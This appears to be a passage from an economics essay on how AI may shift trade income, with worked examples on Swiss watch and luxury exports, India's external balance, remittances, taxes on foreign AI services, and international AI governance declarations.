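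Coca-Cola is a more recent example. The company can restrict supply, and nobody else can sell the original. Yet its share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today, as other companies introduced new drinks. Trammell makes the same point about champagne and Trappist beer, whose origins earn them some premium but haven't stopped newer drinks from gaining market share.

Imas points out that billionaires still buy handmade clothes and art. Trammell replies, in a comment on the essay, that studying a rich person in medieval England wouldn't have revealed how an American on $40,000 spends money today, because most of what the American buys didn't exist then. This is a strong reply, because the rich have bought more handmade things than the poor for centuries, yet economies have moved away from handmade goods as they grew.

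An exporting country can gain even if Trammell is right. If world income quadruples and the share spent on a fixed supply of champagne halves, the price of champagne still doubles. The price rises as long as the share falls by a smaller factor than income grows.

The larger risk to exporters may be that the very rich stop using luxury goods to compete for status. Trammell expects more of them to seek status by owning sports teams, media companies or rocket makers, or just by ranking high on lists of the wealthiest. They can also bid for beach land and historical artefacts, which brings watchmakers no revenue.

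### What Switzerland's watch exports show

*Swiss Watch Industry 2026* (Faurote, 2026) gives figures for a rough test of the price rule. The last two rows of the table are total export value multiplied by expensive watches' share of that value, which was about two thirds in 2015 and 80% in 2025.

| Swiss wristwatch exports | 2015 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of watches | 28.1m | 14.6m | −48% |
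| Value, francs | 20.2bn | 24.4bn | +21% |
| Average export price, francs | 719 | 1,671 | +132% |
| Value of watches above 3,000 francs | about 13.5bn | 19.5bn | about +45% |
| Value of all other watches | about 6.7bn | 4.9bn | about −27% |

The average price more than doubled, but this overstates how much the price of any one watch rose. If a country sells 90 watches for 100 francs and 10 for 10,000, the average is 1,090. If it then sells half as many cheap ones, the average rises to 1,900, although no price has changed. Sales of Switzerland's cheaper watches fell in the decade after Apple launched its own watch in 2015. Buyers who just wanted to know the time had a new alternative, as Trammell would expect, while buyers of expensive watches mostly stayed.

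In the same ten years, world GDP in dollars grew by a little over half and Swiss watch exports by about 40%, so watches took a slightly smaller share of world income. Exports of watches above 3,000 francs grew by nearly 70%, a bit faster than world income, partly because price rises pushed some models over that threshold. Sales of personal luxury goods have grown by 5% a year over 15 years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Luxury goods sales seen returning to growth in 2026, but outlook fragile* (2026). That is roughly as fast as world GDP grew in euros. These figures fit a constant share of income better than the rising share Imas expects.

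In 2026 the trend toward fewer, more expensive Swiss watches reversed. In the first nine months, the number of watches exported rose by 5.5% and their value by 2.8%, so the average price fell by about 2.6%. In the first half of the year, the number of mechanical watches exported at prices below 500 francs rose by 23.8%, according to the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry's *Swiss watch exports in the first half of 2026*. Exports grew by 9.1% in October, according to La Télé's *Les exportations horlogères suisses progressent de 9,1 % en octobre* (2026), but the federation warned that this growth alone is only a limited guide to how well the industry is doing. The price of gold, the strong franc and American tariffs were reducing margins.

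Export revenue can grow without raising a country's income when an imported material, such as gold, becomes more expensive. Suppose a watch sells abroad for 20,000 francs and contains 5,000 francs' worth of imported gold. If the price of gold rises by 40% and the brand raises its own price by 10%, it receives another 2,000 francs for each watch and spends all of it on gold.

### Sellers, owners and suppliers

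Switzerland, France and Italy are the best-known net exporters of luxury goods, and buyers in the United States, China, Japan and the Gulf states spend heavily on them. Figures for goods exports miss part of this trade. Tourists account for 30% to 35% of spending on personal luxury goods, according to Borsa Italiana's *Lusso*. When a Chinese visitor buys a handbag in Paris, the purchase counts as a French travel export. Some goods also only pass through the country they are shipped to. Swiss watch exports to France doubled in October because French buyers sent many of the watches on to other markets.

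The luxury goods industry is small compared with the trade in knowledge services. Bain expects sales of personal luxury goods to reach €367 billion in 2026, or about $403 billion. If AI made buyers 5% richer and they spent 5% more on luxury, sales would rise by about $20 billion a year, and some of that would go to shops in the buyers' own countries. A 10% price cut on India's software exports would cost India $22 billion if it brought no extra sales. India has its own status goods, such as Darjeeling tea, but they earn a tiny fraction of what software does.

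The profits from status goods don't always stay in the country whose name is on the label. Rolex belongs to a foundation in Geneva, but the Swiss watchmakers TAG Heuer and Hublot belong to the French group LVMH, and Gucci belongs to Kering, which is also French. If Gucci raises its prices, Italy keeps little more than the tax on the extra profit.

Workers and suppliers may gain little from higher prices. They earn money for each watch they help make, and Switzerland now exports about half as many as in 2015. Faurote cites a Deloitte survey of 42 executives at parts suppliers, in which 43% called the long fall in volumes a major structural risk. Employment in the industry fell 1.3% in 2025.

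People value the name of Ethiopia's Yirgacheffe coffee, but the beans pass through a foreign roaster before reaching customers. Suppose a bag sells for $20 in Berlin, of which $3 pays for the beans, and customers become willing to pay $23. If they want the coffee for its origin, roasters will compete for the limited supply of beans until the beans cost $6, doubling Ethiopia's export price. If they care more about the roaster's brand, the roaster will keep the extra $3. Ethiopia has trademarked the names of several of its coffees abroad to strengthen its position, but much of its coffee still sells at prices that follow the world market.

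### If AI makes a few people much richer

The luxury market already depends heavily on the very rich. Bain estimates that top customers will spend about €780 billion in 2026, more than half of all luxury spending, which includes cars, hotels and yachts. They account for 48% of spending on personal luxury goods. The number of people who buy such goods has fallen from 400 million in 2022 to 315 million, while average spending per buyer rose by about 7% in 2026.

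Suppose AI raises the incomes of these top customers by 20% and cuts everyone else's by 10%. If both groups change their luxury spending in proportion to their incomes, the top customers spend €35 billion more and the others €19 billion less, so the market grows by 4.4%. But someone who buys one designer belt a year can easily do without it, so the other customers may cut their luxury spending by more than 10%. If they cut it by 20%, they spend €38 billion less and the market shrinks by 0.8%.

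Either way, sellers of the most expensive goods would gain and sellers of belts and shoes would lose. A similar split is already happening. Bain expects jewellery sales to grow by 8% to 10% in 2026 and shoe sales to fall by 3% to 5%, partly because of price rises, according to Analist.nl's *Bain & Company*. AI probably isn't the main cause of luxury's shrinking customer base. Bain also sees people moving their spending from luxury goods to travel, spas and fine dining, which helps tourism exporters.

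Top customers might also invest most of their extra income instead of spending it. Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg could take Meta's profits as dividends and spend them, but prefers to have the company build data centres. Imas replied that if investment becomes less profitable, the rich will spend more. So while AI companies earn high returns, their owners may buy fewer watches than their wealth would suggest.

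Much of this wealth is in shares, whose prices can fall. European luxury shares have dropped by about 22% in 2026, and BNN Bloomberg reports that recent losses partly reflect fears that falling technology shares will make Americans poorer. If those fears are right, luxury exporters would be a poor hedge against a slump in AI, although they might still do well if AI succeeds.

### Local brands, tariffs and second-hand watches

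Buyers can also decide that their own country's goods confer more status. In China, the share of consumers who intend to buy local brands is six times what it was in 2019, according to Bain. Sales of Swiss watches there fell by more than a third over two years (the Swiss government's SME Portal, *watchmaking industry remains under pressure*). Bain expects luxury sales in mainland China to shrink by 1% to 3% in 2026, which it attributes to younger buyers' taste for local brands and a new tax on the richest buyers.

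Taxes and tariffs hit sellers of goods in fixed supply especially hard, because the price is already as high as buyers will accept. Suppose Americans buy 17% of Switzerland's watches, as they did in 2025, and keep spending the same total amount when their government imposes a 39% tariff. About 28% of that money then goes to the American government, and Swiss watch exporters lose 4.8% of their revenue. The United States did impose a tariff at that rate on Swiss goods in 2025, and watch shipments there slumped. They jumped 85.7% in September 2026, partly because they had been so low a year earlier, according to IDEX Online's *US Surge Drives 11.7% Rise in Swiss Watch Exports*.

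New durable status goods also compete with second-hand ones. Second-hand luxury sales are worth about €202 billion and grew three to four times as fast as sales of new luxury goods between 2019 and 2025. When one American sells a Rolex to another, Switzerland earns nothing, though a good resale price may make people willing to pay more for a new one.

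## How an exporting country can absorb or offset the loss

Tourism and watch exports can't replace what a large seller of knowledge services might lose. In the earlier worked example, a country whose firms didn't adopt AI lost 1.5% of GDP when the price of its services fell by 30%. Such a country has to borrow to cover the loss, import less or sell more of something else. A weaker currency usually causes the last two.

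### A weaker currency

Suppose exports and imports are each 20% of GDP, and the dollar becomes 1% more expensive in local currency. If exporters keep their local prices, foreigners pay 1% less and buy more, while residents pay 1% more for imports and buy less. For small changes:

improvement in the trade balance = 20% of GDP × (export elasticity + import elasticity − 1) × depreciation

The elasticities measure the percentage by which foreigners buy more exports, and residents buy fewer imports, for each 1% change in price. The formula subtracts 1 because a 1% depreciation makes the remaining imports cost 1% more. If the elasticities add up to 1.5, each 1% of depreciation improves the balance by 0.1% of GDP, so recovering 1.5% of GDP takes a depreciation of about 15%. If they add up to less than 1, a weaker currency makes the balance worse. That can happen in the first months, while old contracts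 still bind buyers.

A 15% depreciation costs the country more than the original loss. Imports that used to cost 20% of GDP now cost 23%, while exports sell for the same local price. In dollars the exports are 13% cheaper, so the terms of trade fall by another 13%, and real income falls by roughly another 3% of GDP. John Maynard Keynes argued similarly in 1929 that war reparations would cost Germany more than the sum it owed if it had to cut its export prices to earn the money.

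| Sum of the elasticities | Depreciation needed | Further loss of real income |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 30% | 6% of GDP |
| 1.5 | 15% | 3% of GDP |
| 2 | 7.5% | 1.5% of GDP |
| 2.5 | 5% | 1% of GDP |

The table probably overstates the cost, especially in the first row, where the change is too big for the formula. People who have lost income also buy fewer imports even if the exchange rate doesn't change, as the economist Bertil Ohlin argued in reply to Keynes. If a fifth of their lost spending would have gone on imports, the depreciation needed in the second row falls from 15% to 12%.

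A country can avoid the further loss if it sells goods, such as rice or plain T-shirts, whose world price it can't affect. A weaker currency then leaves the dollar price unchanged but makes exporting more profitable, so producers expand. If the responses of exporters and importers again add up to 1.5, a 5% depreciation is enough.

Depreciation helps much less in the service whose exports fell. A 15% depreciation lowers a Manila bookkeeper's wage from $12 an hour to $10.43. If the cost of an agent that can do the whole job is falling 13-fold a year, it falls by the same proportion in about three weeks. The bookkeeping firm also pays its AI supplier in dollars, so the fee rises by 15% in pesos. Most of the new export income therefore has to come from other industries, and a displaced bookkeeper may not have the skills to work in them.

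### India's external balance

India had a services surplus of $216.6 billion in the financial year ending March 2026, according to the RBI's *Developments in India’s Balance of Payments during the Fourth Quarter* (2026). That covered 64% of its goods deficit, and money from Indians abroad more than covered the rest. The current account was still in deficit, mainly because of payments to foreign investors. The April–June figures in the table come from the RBI's *Developments in India’s Balance of Payments during the First Quarter* (2026), and the July–September figures from IANS's *India's CAD dips to 2 per cent of GDP in July-September quarter* (2026).

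| India, $bn | 2025-26 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | −337.3 | −86.1 | −88.6 |
| Services | +216.6 | +51.6 | +53.9 |
| Investment income and foreign wages | −48.2 | −10.5 | −21.7 |
| Remittances and other transfers | +143.6 | +40.8 | about +37 |
| Current account | −25.2 | −4.2 | −19.2 |

India's services surplus was 8% higher than a year earlier in April–June and 6% higher in July–September. Over those six months it covered 60% of the goods deficit, down from 63% a year earlier, because goods imports rose sharply in the spring.

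In October, ICICI Bank calculated that India's services surplus had fallen 10% in September, according to Webindia123's *India's services trade cushion faces pressure as imports outpace exports* (2026). This was a false alarm because the estimate used provisional exports of about $36 billion, which later data raised to $39.3 billion.

If AI cut the services surplus by a tenth, India would lose about $22 billion a year, or half a per cent of GDP. With export and import elasticities of 0.75 each, a depreciation of the rupee of about 4% would offset the loss. The depreciation needed is likely to be larger, since oil made up more than a fifth of India's goods imports in 2025-26, and people don't use much less oil when the rupee falls.

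A change of 4% would be hard to notice among the rupee's recent movements. The dollar fell from 96.9 rupees in May 2026 to about 92 in early December, according to Business Today's *The rupee is back near 92 after hitting 96.9 in May* (2026). In October the rupee was close to its low again, and the RBI's governor called it undervalued on its real effective exchange rate, which allows for inflation in India and its trading partners (Kochuveedan (2026), in *Rupee ends at 5-month low of 96.78 despite RBI rate hike*). Lost service income didn't cause the weakness, because the surplus was growing. A more likely cause is that foreign investors withdrew a net $9.6 billion from Indian shares and bonds in April–June.

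### Money that migrants send home

Remittances to India are about two thirds as large as its services surplus. In the Philippines they are about 8% of GDP, roughly the same as outsourcing revenue, and in Sri Lanka they are several times what the IT and outsourcing industry earns. Remittances have an advantage over exports as a way to replace the lost income, because a country doesn't have to cut its prices to receive them. If a Filipino electrician in Riyadh sends home $500 a month, that money converts into 15% more pesos after a 15% depreciation.

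AI could raise migrants' earnings if it automates office work long before manual work. People who gain from AI will want bigger houses, more restaurant meals and more help with elderly parents, and migrants do much of that work. Employers would compete for migrants and might press governments to admit more.

But laid-off office workers may look for the same jobs as migrants, which would hold wages down, and their governments may then admit fewer migrants. Many migrants also work in offices. More than a quarter of India's remittances come from the United States, where many Indians write software, and more than a third come from the Gulf states, where many work in construction.

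Suppose a country receives remittances worth 8% of GDP, three quarters of them from manual workers. If manual workers' remittances rise by 10% and office workers' fall by 30%, the two changes cancel out, at 0.6% of GDP each. To make up a loss of 1.5% of GDP, total remittances would have to rise by 19%. Remittances probably protect the Philippines better than India, because so many Filipinos abroad are nurses, seafarers, cleaners and builders. That protection would weaken if robots became able to do manual work.

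Recent growth in remittances is weak evidence of AI's effects. Indians abroad sent home $42.9 billion in April–June 2026, 29% more than a year earlier, but growth slowed to 3% in the next quarter. The rupee's low in May may have encouraged people to send money early.

Indians abroad also put a net $122.8 billion into Indian bank accounts in July–September, compared with $2.5 billion a year earlier, IANS reports. Unlike remittances, these deposits are loans. They can give India more time to adjust, but it has to repay them with interest.

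### Shares in the companies that gain

A country could also buy shares in the companies that profit when its services get cheaper. In the interview with Patel, Trammell urged developing countries to start now, either through a sovereign wealth fund, which invests on behalf of the state, or by subsidising citizens' purchases. Because AI could arrive quickly, Trammell would put this ahead of retraining workers, but wouldn't rely on it alone.

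To earn 1.5% of GDP a year at a 5% return, a country would need holdings worth 30% of GDP, or about $140 billion for the Philippines and $1.25 trillion for India. If the economy grows by 3% a year and the lost income grows with it, the fund has to reinvest 3% of its value each year and can spend only 2%, so it needs assets worth 75% of GDP. But Trammell expects high returns if AI can do a large share of all work. At 10% a year, and with no growth in the loss, holdings of 15% of GDP would be enough.

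Few countries come close to this.

- Norway's oil fund is worth roughly four times the country's GDP.
- The Philippines set up its Maharlika fund in 2023 with 125 billion pesos, about half a per cent of GDP, largely to invest at home.
- India's National Investment and Infrastructure Fund brings foreign money into Indian projects, so it does the opposite of what Trammell recommends.

Two Pacific countries that once exported phosphate show how much the management of a savings fund matters. Kiribati's mines closed in 1979, but a fund that the colonial government started in 1956 is now worth well over a year's GDP and helps pay for public services. Nauru had a similar fund and lost most of it through bad investments and overspending.

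The central banks of India and the Philippines held foreign reserves worth roughly 17% and 23% of GDP in 2025. They keep most of this money in safe bonds and gold so that they can support the currency in a crisis. They could move some of it into shares, as the Swiss National Bank has done with about a quarter of its foreign currency. Otherwise a country can pay for foreign shares only by exporting more than it imports or by selling some of its own assets to foreigners. India already pays $48 billion a year more in investment income and foreign wages than it receives.

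A country needs less money to buy shares as insurance than to live off their income. A permanent loss of 1.5% of GDP a year is worth 30% of GDP today at a 5% interest rate. If shares in the companies that gain from AI triple when outsourcing income disappears, holdings worth 15% of GDP would gain 30% of GDP and cover the whole loss. If AI disappoints and the shares halve, the country loses 7.5% of GDP but keeps its outsourcing income. However, share prices already include some of AI's expected success, so they may not triple even if AI does very well.

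It's also unclear which shares to buy. Imas compared electricity, whose benefits went mostly to the businesses and households that used it, with social media, whose profits went to the platforms. A fund that tracks the whole stock market will capture the gains if AI resembles electricity, but if a few companies keep them, a country has to own shares in those companies. Patel pointed out that an American index leaves out unlisted AI laboratories and South Korean chip makers. Trammell was less worried, because private companies make up well under 20% of the value of sizeable American firms, and the laboratories were preparing to list. Anthropic has since published its prospectus.

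### Taxing foreign AI services

A government could instead tax the fees that local firms pay to foreign AI suppliers. Whether foreigners bear any of the tax depends on how much profit the supplier makes. In *Burning the Bridge*, a supplier and its customer share the saving that remains after the tax:

amount the supplier receives = z × (cost of using staff) ÷ (1 + tax rate) + (1 − z) × (supplier's own cost)

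Here z is again the supplier's share of the saving. On the Cebu complaints contract, staff would cost $50 and the agent costs its supplier $5 to run. A 10% tax has these effects:

| | Competing suppliers (z = 0) | Equal split (z = 0.5) | Dominant supplier (z = 0.89) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee before the tax | $5.00 | $27.50 | $45.00 |
| Supplier receives after the tax | $5.00 | $25.23 | $40.96 |
| Firm pays, including the tax | $5.50 | $27.75 | $45.06 |
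| Government collects | $0.50 | $2.52 | $4.10 |
| Country's gain | $0 | $2.27 | $4.04 |

Competing suppliers already sell at cost and can sell elsewhere, so the Cebu firm pays the whole tax. A dominant supplier can't pass on much of the tax, because the firm would go back to using staff if the fee rose far above $45.

Google's response to digital services taxes suggests that AI companies would pass a similar tax on to their customers. When Britain, Austria and Turkey taxed digital services in 2020, Google added a surcharge of 2% to 5% to the price of advertisements shown there. Google sells to millions of customers at standard prices without bargaining with each one, and most AI subscriptions are sold the same way. A large outsourcing company that negotiates its own contract might get better terms.

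The tax also makes exporters less competitive. When suppliers compete, the Cebu firm's costs rise from $55 to $55.50, while a rival in Colombo still charges $55. The government could refund the tax to exporters, but then it would collect money only from firms that serve local customers. Firms can also avoid the tax by running an open-weight model on their own computers.

The tax would also raise little money. If Indian software exporters spent 2% of their revenue on foreign AI, a 10% tax on that spending would bring in about $0.4 billion a year, or 0.01% of GDP. India introduced a similar 6% levy on online advertising sold by foreign companies in 2016, and a 2% levy on foreign online sellers in 2020. It had scrapped both by April 2025, after years of American complaints and tariff threats.

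### Customs duties on electronic transmissions

In 1998, WTO members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. They renewed this moratorium every two years or so until it expired in March 2026 at a ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon. The US Trade Representative (USTR) blamed Brazil and Turkey, and counted 164 members in favour of an extension to the end of 2030 (*Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference*, 2026). Brazil and Turkey were willing to extend it for two years, according to Jose (2026) in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*.

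The moratorium lapsed twice before, after failed conferences in 1999 and 2003, and members later restored it, but they haven't this time. Turkey announced in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension, but the WTO's General Council met in early October without reaching a decision (Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*). The next ministerial conference is due in 2028.

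Many countries have made the same promise to each other. In March, 67 members agreed on a way to bring a separate Agreement on Electronic Commerce into force among themselves. That agreement would ban the duties permanently. Another pledge, which 23 members had joined by May, took effect on May 8. In October the United States criticised the WTO's head for accepting the deposit of the Agreement on Electronic Commerce, and the EU defended her right to do so, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

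A country outside these groups can now charge a customs duty on foreign AI services without breaking a WTO promise about electronic transmissions. Little has changed in practice, because the moratorium was a political commitment that members couldn't enforce through the WTO's dispute system. Jose thinks practical difficulties probably did more than the moratorium to deter duties. An AI system's answer doesn't pass through a customs checkpoint when it crosses the border. Members also never agreed whether the moratorium covered the content of a transmission or only the signal that carries it.

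The moratorium on customs duties never covered domestic taxes such as value added tax and India's levies, which are easier to collect. But a country that has promised under the General Agreement on Trade in Services to treat foreign computer companies like its own could break that promise by taxing only foreign AI.

Taxes on imported digital services could hurt countries that export knowledge services. India sells far more digital services than it buys, so it would lose if these taxes spread. In 2025 an American senator proposed a 25% tax on payments that American companies make to foreign workers and outsourcing firms for services used in the United States.

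### Insurance for commodity exporters

Countries that exported coffee, cocoa or copper faced sudden falls in income long before AI, and two international schemes lent or gave them money. The IMF set up its Compensatory Financing Facility in 1963. It lent to countries whose export earnings had fallen below their medium-term trend for reasons outside their control, and they had three to five years to repay. In 1975 the European Economic Community started STABEX, which made up for falls in its African, Caribbean and Pacific partners' earnings from particular farm products, mostly sold to Europe. The poorest countries didn't have to repay the money, and from 1990 no country did.

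Both schemes compared a year's earnings with an average, which works for a bad harvest but not for a lasting fall. The IMF used a five-year average centred on the bad year, so it had to forecast the last two years. STABEX originally used the previous four years and paid only if earnings had fallen by at least 7.5%. Suppose a country's earnings fall from 100 to 80 and stay there:

| Year after the fall | Lost earnings | IMF loan | STABEX payment |
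|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 15 |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The IMF would lend 12 in total, which the country would have to repay. STABEX would pay 45 in total, a little over two years' losses.

When coffee and cocoa prices fell around 1980, STABEX could pay only about half of the claims for that year, and less than half for the next. The money often arrived a year or more late, sometimes after prices had recovered. STABEX ended in 2000. The IMF lent heavily through its facility in the late 1970s and early 1980s, but attached stricter conditions from 1983. Countries stopped using the facility, and the IMF closed it in 2009.

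Administrators of a similar scheme for knowledge services would have trouble deciding when to pay. Sri Lanka's 15.5% fall in IT and outsourcing earnings would be large enough to trigger a STABEX payment, even if earnings fell because programmers emigrated and sent money home. If a call centre in Manila kept all its contracts but paid half of its revenue to a foreign AI supplier, its export earnings wouldn't fall, and the Philippines would receive no payment.

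## What gains and losses mean for international AI governance

STABEX paid out because European governments had agreed to fund it. A similar scheme for knowledge services would also need an international agreement. What a government would want from that agreement would depend partly on what its country buys and sells, though it may also have concerns other than trade.

### Four kinds of rule

People use "AI governance" for at least four different things:

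- Safety limits on the most advanced models, such as compulsory tests before release or a ban on training models above a certain capability.
- Access rules, which decide who can buy models and computing power and whether a supplier's government can cut them off.
- Benefit sharing, in which other countries get access to AI, or part of the income it produces, at someone else's expense.
- Tax and labour rules, such as a levy on foreign AI services or a caller's right to speak to a person.

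Safety limits affect trade only if they change what AI costs or what it can do. Suppose a rule delays every new model by a month for testing. If the cost of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold a year, it falls by about 19% in a month. The bookkeeping firm in Manila would then pay $5 instead of about $4 for the AI's share of each set of accounts, a difference that hardly matters on a $65 set. A rule that stopped models from becoming more capable would matter much more, because the next big price fall depends on agents taking over the five hours that people still spend on each set.

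### What each group would want

The table shows what each group would favour if its government cared only about the country's real income.

| Group | Limits on advanced models | Access | Benefit sharing | Tax and labour rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net sellers with high adoption (India, United Kingdom) | Weakly against | Strongly for | India for, Britain against paying | Against taxes on traded services |
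| Net sellers with low adoption (Philippines, Sri Lanka) | For, if they slow the fall in prices | For | Strongly for | For customers' right to a human agent |
| Net buyers (Japan, Germany, Saudi Arabia) | Weakly against | Strongly for | Against paying | For taxing dominant suppliers |
| Tourism and status-good exporters (Maldives, Switzerland) | Little direct interest | For | Depends on who their customers are | Depends on who their customers are |
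| AI suppliers (United States, China) | Against limits that spare their rivals | For, but under their own control | Against | Against foreign taxes on their firms |

For nearly every group of countries, access to AI matters more than the price of traded services. In the OECD model, Britain is about 8% richer after ten years if its firms adopt AI along with everyone else's, but no richer if its firms are the only ones that don't. A 10% fall in the price of digital services would cost Britain about 0.7% of GDP, because it exports more of them than it imports, and would save Japan about 0.1%. Net sellers and net buyers therefore have nearly the same interest in access, even though they have opposite interests in the price.

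Countries that export knowledge services but have low AI adoption have the clearest reason to want limits on AI. If a quarter of Philippine contact-centre staff had to move to average jobs, the country would lose roughly $4 billion a year, so each month's delay would be worth about $330 million. But the Philippines can't cause the delay by itself, because an American bank could still buy the software and close its Manila centre. Only rules in the customers' countries could protect these jobs, and politicians there have their own workers to think about. For example, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, a 2025 American bill, would let callers ask for an agent based in the United States, which wouldn't protect jobs in Manila.

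Tourism and luxury exporters care mostly about who gets the gains from AI in their customers' countries. The Maldives would do best if rich countries spread those gains among the office workers who take beach holidays. Swiss watchmakers sell more to the very rich, so they have less reason to want redistribution. Neither the Maldives nor Switzerland has much influence over American or German taxes.

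Safety limits could help or hurt AI suppliers. A $10 million safety test would use a tenth of the revenue of a company with $100 million in sales but only a thousandth for one with $10 billion, so expensive tests can protect the leaders from new competitors. Limits that bind only American companies, however, help Chinese ones. The United States is the largest net seller of digital services, which gives it another reason to oppose foreign taxes on them.

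### Slower deployment or faster access?

A country that loses from cheaper services could ask the world to slow down, or it could ask for help in catching up. In the earlier worked example, a country produced knowledge services worth 10% of its GDP, and its net exports were half of that. Its real income changes as follows:

| | World price stays the same | World price falls 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Its firms don't adopt AI | 0 | −1.5% |
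| Its firms adopt AI | +3.0% | +0.6% |

The country does best if its own firms have AI and its rivals' firms don't. Every other exporter wants the same advantage, so no international rule can provide it. The realistic choice is between a world where nobody has AI (no change) and one where everybody does (a gain of 0.6%).

In the example, the country is slightly better off with access to AI than if nobody had it, but only because the example assumes that everyone keeps working and that the AI is free. The gain would disappear if about one in fifteen of the country's knowledge workers never found another job, or if foreign AI suppliers took about 6.6% of the sector's revenue. Larger losses of either kind would leave the country worse off than if nobody had AI.

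A slowdown also only postpones the loss. A year's delay saves a country that doesn't adopt AI 1.5% of GDP once, while being able to adopt it is worth 2.1% of GDP in every year after the price has fallen, the difference between losing 1.5% and gaining 0.6%. A country could combine the two by using the extra year to train people and connect its firms.

Small countries have another reason to ask for access to AI, even if they would prefer a slowdown. They can get access from one willing supplier, but a slowdown needs the consent of both the United States and China. A Philippine minister who asks for computing power and training may be asking for what the country can get. It is therefore hard to tell from public statements whether a government would prefer less AI.

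People who worry that AI will displace workers may oppose AI regulation as well as support it. In *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines*, Ferrer (2026) writes that the outsourcing industry, which had 1.57 million workers in 2023, faces direct displacement as AI takes over routine work. Yet the article opposes the AI bills before the Philippine legislature because they would regulate an AI economy that the country doesn't have. The trade argument supports Ferrer's opposition, because a Philippine law that held back Philippine firms would leave the world price unchanged and turn the country's gain of 0.6% into a loss of 1.5%.

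People within the country would disagree too. On the Cebu complaints contract, before rivals caught up, a cheap AI agent shifted $45 from wages to rent, taxes and profit. The owners would want faster access to AI, while the staff would want it introduced more slowly. The government's requests in international negotiations may depend on which group it listens to.

### When a supplier's government cuts off access

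On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, and it did.

Suppose the Manila firm had depended on one of the withdrawn models. It has 200 clients but only enough staff for 1,000 hours of work a month, because AI halves the time each set of accounts takes. About 127 sets would have fallen due over the 19 days, but the staff could have finished only 63 by hand. About a third of the clients would have received their accounts late, and some would have found another bookkeeper.

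The 19-day cut-off probably did little damage. Invoice matching doesn't need the newest model, and a firm could have switched to an older model or another company's model within days. Exporters of advanced software work had fewer alternatives, though 19 days isn't long for them either. But firms that use AI for years let staff go and stop training new ones, so a cut-off in 2030 could do much more harm than one in 2026.

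A lasting restriction would cost more. In the IMF model, halving poorer countries' productivity gains from AI costs them about 1 point of GDP. For the Philippines, that is three to ten times the direct loss from a 10% fall in the price of digital services.

A country that buys AI from abroad can protect its access by using several suppliers, or by running open-weight models on computers it controls, since no government can withdraw a model that users have already downloaded. But this interest in access conflicts with safety. Developers who signed the Paris Call, a November 2026 declaration, promised to build ways to shut down their models. These reassure people who fear losing control of an AI system, but a supplier's government could order the supplier to use them against foreign customers. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, which makes it attractive to importers worried about losing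 access but also raises safety concerns.

### The New Delhi declaration

India held an international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The Week (2026), an Indian magazine, reports that 88 countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, including the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Brazil, Ethiopia and Bhutan. More than 90 have now endorsed it, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*. The preamble, which NewsX reprints, links the promise of AI to humanity sharing its benefits.

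India's priorities fit those of a net seller with high adoption. The declaration has seven themes, including wider access to AI resources, economic growth, skills and science. Only one, "secure and trusted AI", is mainly about safety. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the summit had also brought commitments of more than $250 billion for infrastructure in India.

Countries with opposite trade interests all endorsed the same declaration, so we can't tell from the endorsements what any of them wants. Fortune (2026) noted that the declaration isn't binding and that the week of the summit produced much more investment than commitments. Many people had hoped the summit would help "middle powers" keep the benefits of AI from going to a handful of American and Chinese companies. The American and Chinese governments could sign because the declaration required nothing of those companies.

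### The UN's panel and Global Dialogue

The United Nations has set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to collect evidence and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to bring governments together to discuss it. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in a discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

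Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" (Group of 77, 2026). The Group of 77 is a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that negotiates together at the UN. Uruguay asked on their behalf for lasting help with skills and institutions, technology transfer, fair access to data and digital infrastructure, and voluntary financing. It also supported safety, transparency and human oversight, provided that poorer countries got help putting them into practice.

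The statement doesn't mention export prices, lost jobs or a slower pace. The bloc includes India and the Philippines, which sell knowledge services, Saudi Arabia, which buys them, and the Maldives, which sells tourism. A joint statement has to leave out whatever the members disagree about, which may include the price of knowledge services. Their shared interest is access, which is most of what the group asked for.

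The group also wanted respect for "policy space", diplomats' term for a government's freedom to choose its own rules. That freedom could include taxing foreign AI services, although this isn't in the statement. A member could already impose such a tax without breaking the WTO's moratorium on digital customs duties, which has lapsed.

The Group of 77 insisted that states must remain at the centre of the process, but European governments had a different emphasis. In the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a European Commission official called the presence of "all relevant stakeholders" equally important. In UN usage, that phrase covers companies, researchers and campaigners as well as governments.

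### Who signed the safety texts

Two later documents are more specific about safety. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), released on 21 September with signatures from leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission, calls for compulsory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and work towards an international institution that could set standards and check compliance. By the next day 21 countries had signed, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

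The second document is the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), from a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November. Governments, researchers and companies promised a common way of evaluating advanced models, and developers promised to disclose known risks. Canada's first list of signatories had six countries and ten companies, according to Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Two weeks after that, Macron put the number of national leaders at 18.

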